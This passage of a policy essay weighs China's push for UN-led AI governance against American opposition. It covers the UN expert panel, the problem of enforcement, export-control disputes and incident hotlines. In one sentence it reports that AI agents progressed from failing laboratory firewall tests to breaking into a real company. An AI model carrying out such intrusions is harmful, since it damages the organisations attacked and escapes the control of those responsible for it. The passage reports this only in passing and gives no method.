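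The UN already has some institutions for AI governance. A scientific panel of 40 experts presented preliminary findings in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Support also extends beyond China's usual partners. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers agreed on 25 November to back multilateral governance of military AI, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. However, their statement refers to the UN's "due role" (应有作用), which commits the Netherlands to less than China's phrase "main channel" would.

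Critics object that the UN is slow. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and governments did not discuss its first findings until eleven months later. In that time, AI agents went from failing against ordinary firewalls in a Shanghai laboratory's tests to breaking into a real company. China's supporters can fairly reply that talks between Beijing and Washington have also been slow. The two governments agreed to talk in May and had still not announced a working incident channel in November. Speed also matters less for definitions and scientific assessments than for emergencies, so the UN could work on definitions and assessments while a direct line handles emergencies.

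Enforcement is a harder problem for the Chinese position. General Assembly resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but China and the United States can each veto them. Supporters might argue that an AI agency could work like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed. But governments would have to open their laboratories to inspectors, and China has not offered to open its own. Its emphasis on each country's right to choose its own policies suggests that it would be reluctant to do so.

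The American government rejects a strong UN role in governing AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's transcript. China therefore risks little by supporting such a role, since it can expect the United States to block it. China could make its support more convincing by inviting UN experts to observe the pre-release tests of one Chinese frontier model, which would not require American consent.

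China and the United States disagree most sharply over export controls. In an editorial on 12 November, China Daily accused Washington of preaching AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On 4 December, Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to A News. Bessent counters that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. China has itself proposed controlling exports of AI tools that can hack, which makes it harder for China to object to export controls in principle, though it can still dispute how far they should go.

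The complaint is most persuasive when made on behalf of other countries. Yao argues that export controls and rival technical standards give smaller states fewer choices and make cross-border cooperation more expensive. A government that cannot buy enough chips will also struggle to test the models its hospitals use. Washington could partly answer this objection by licensing chips for public testing centres in such countries, which would do little to reduce its lead.

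The dispute over technology exports is a poor reason to delay incident notices. The hotline between Washington and Moscow operated while Western governments banned many technology exports to the Soviet Union, and the two sides could exchange messages without agreeing on trade policy.
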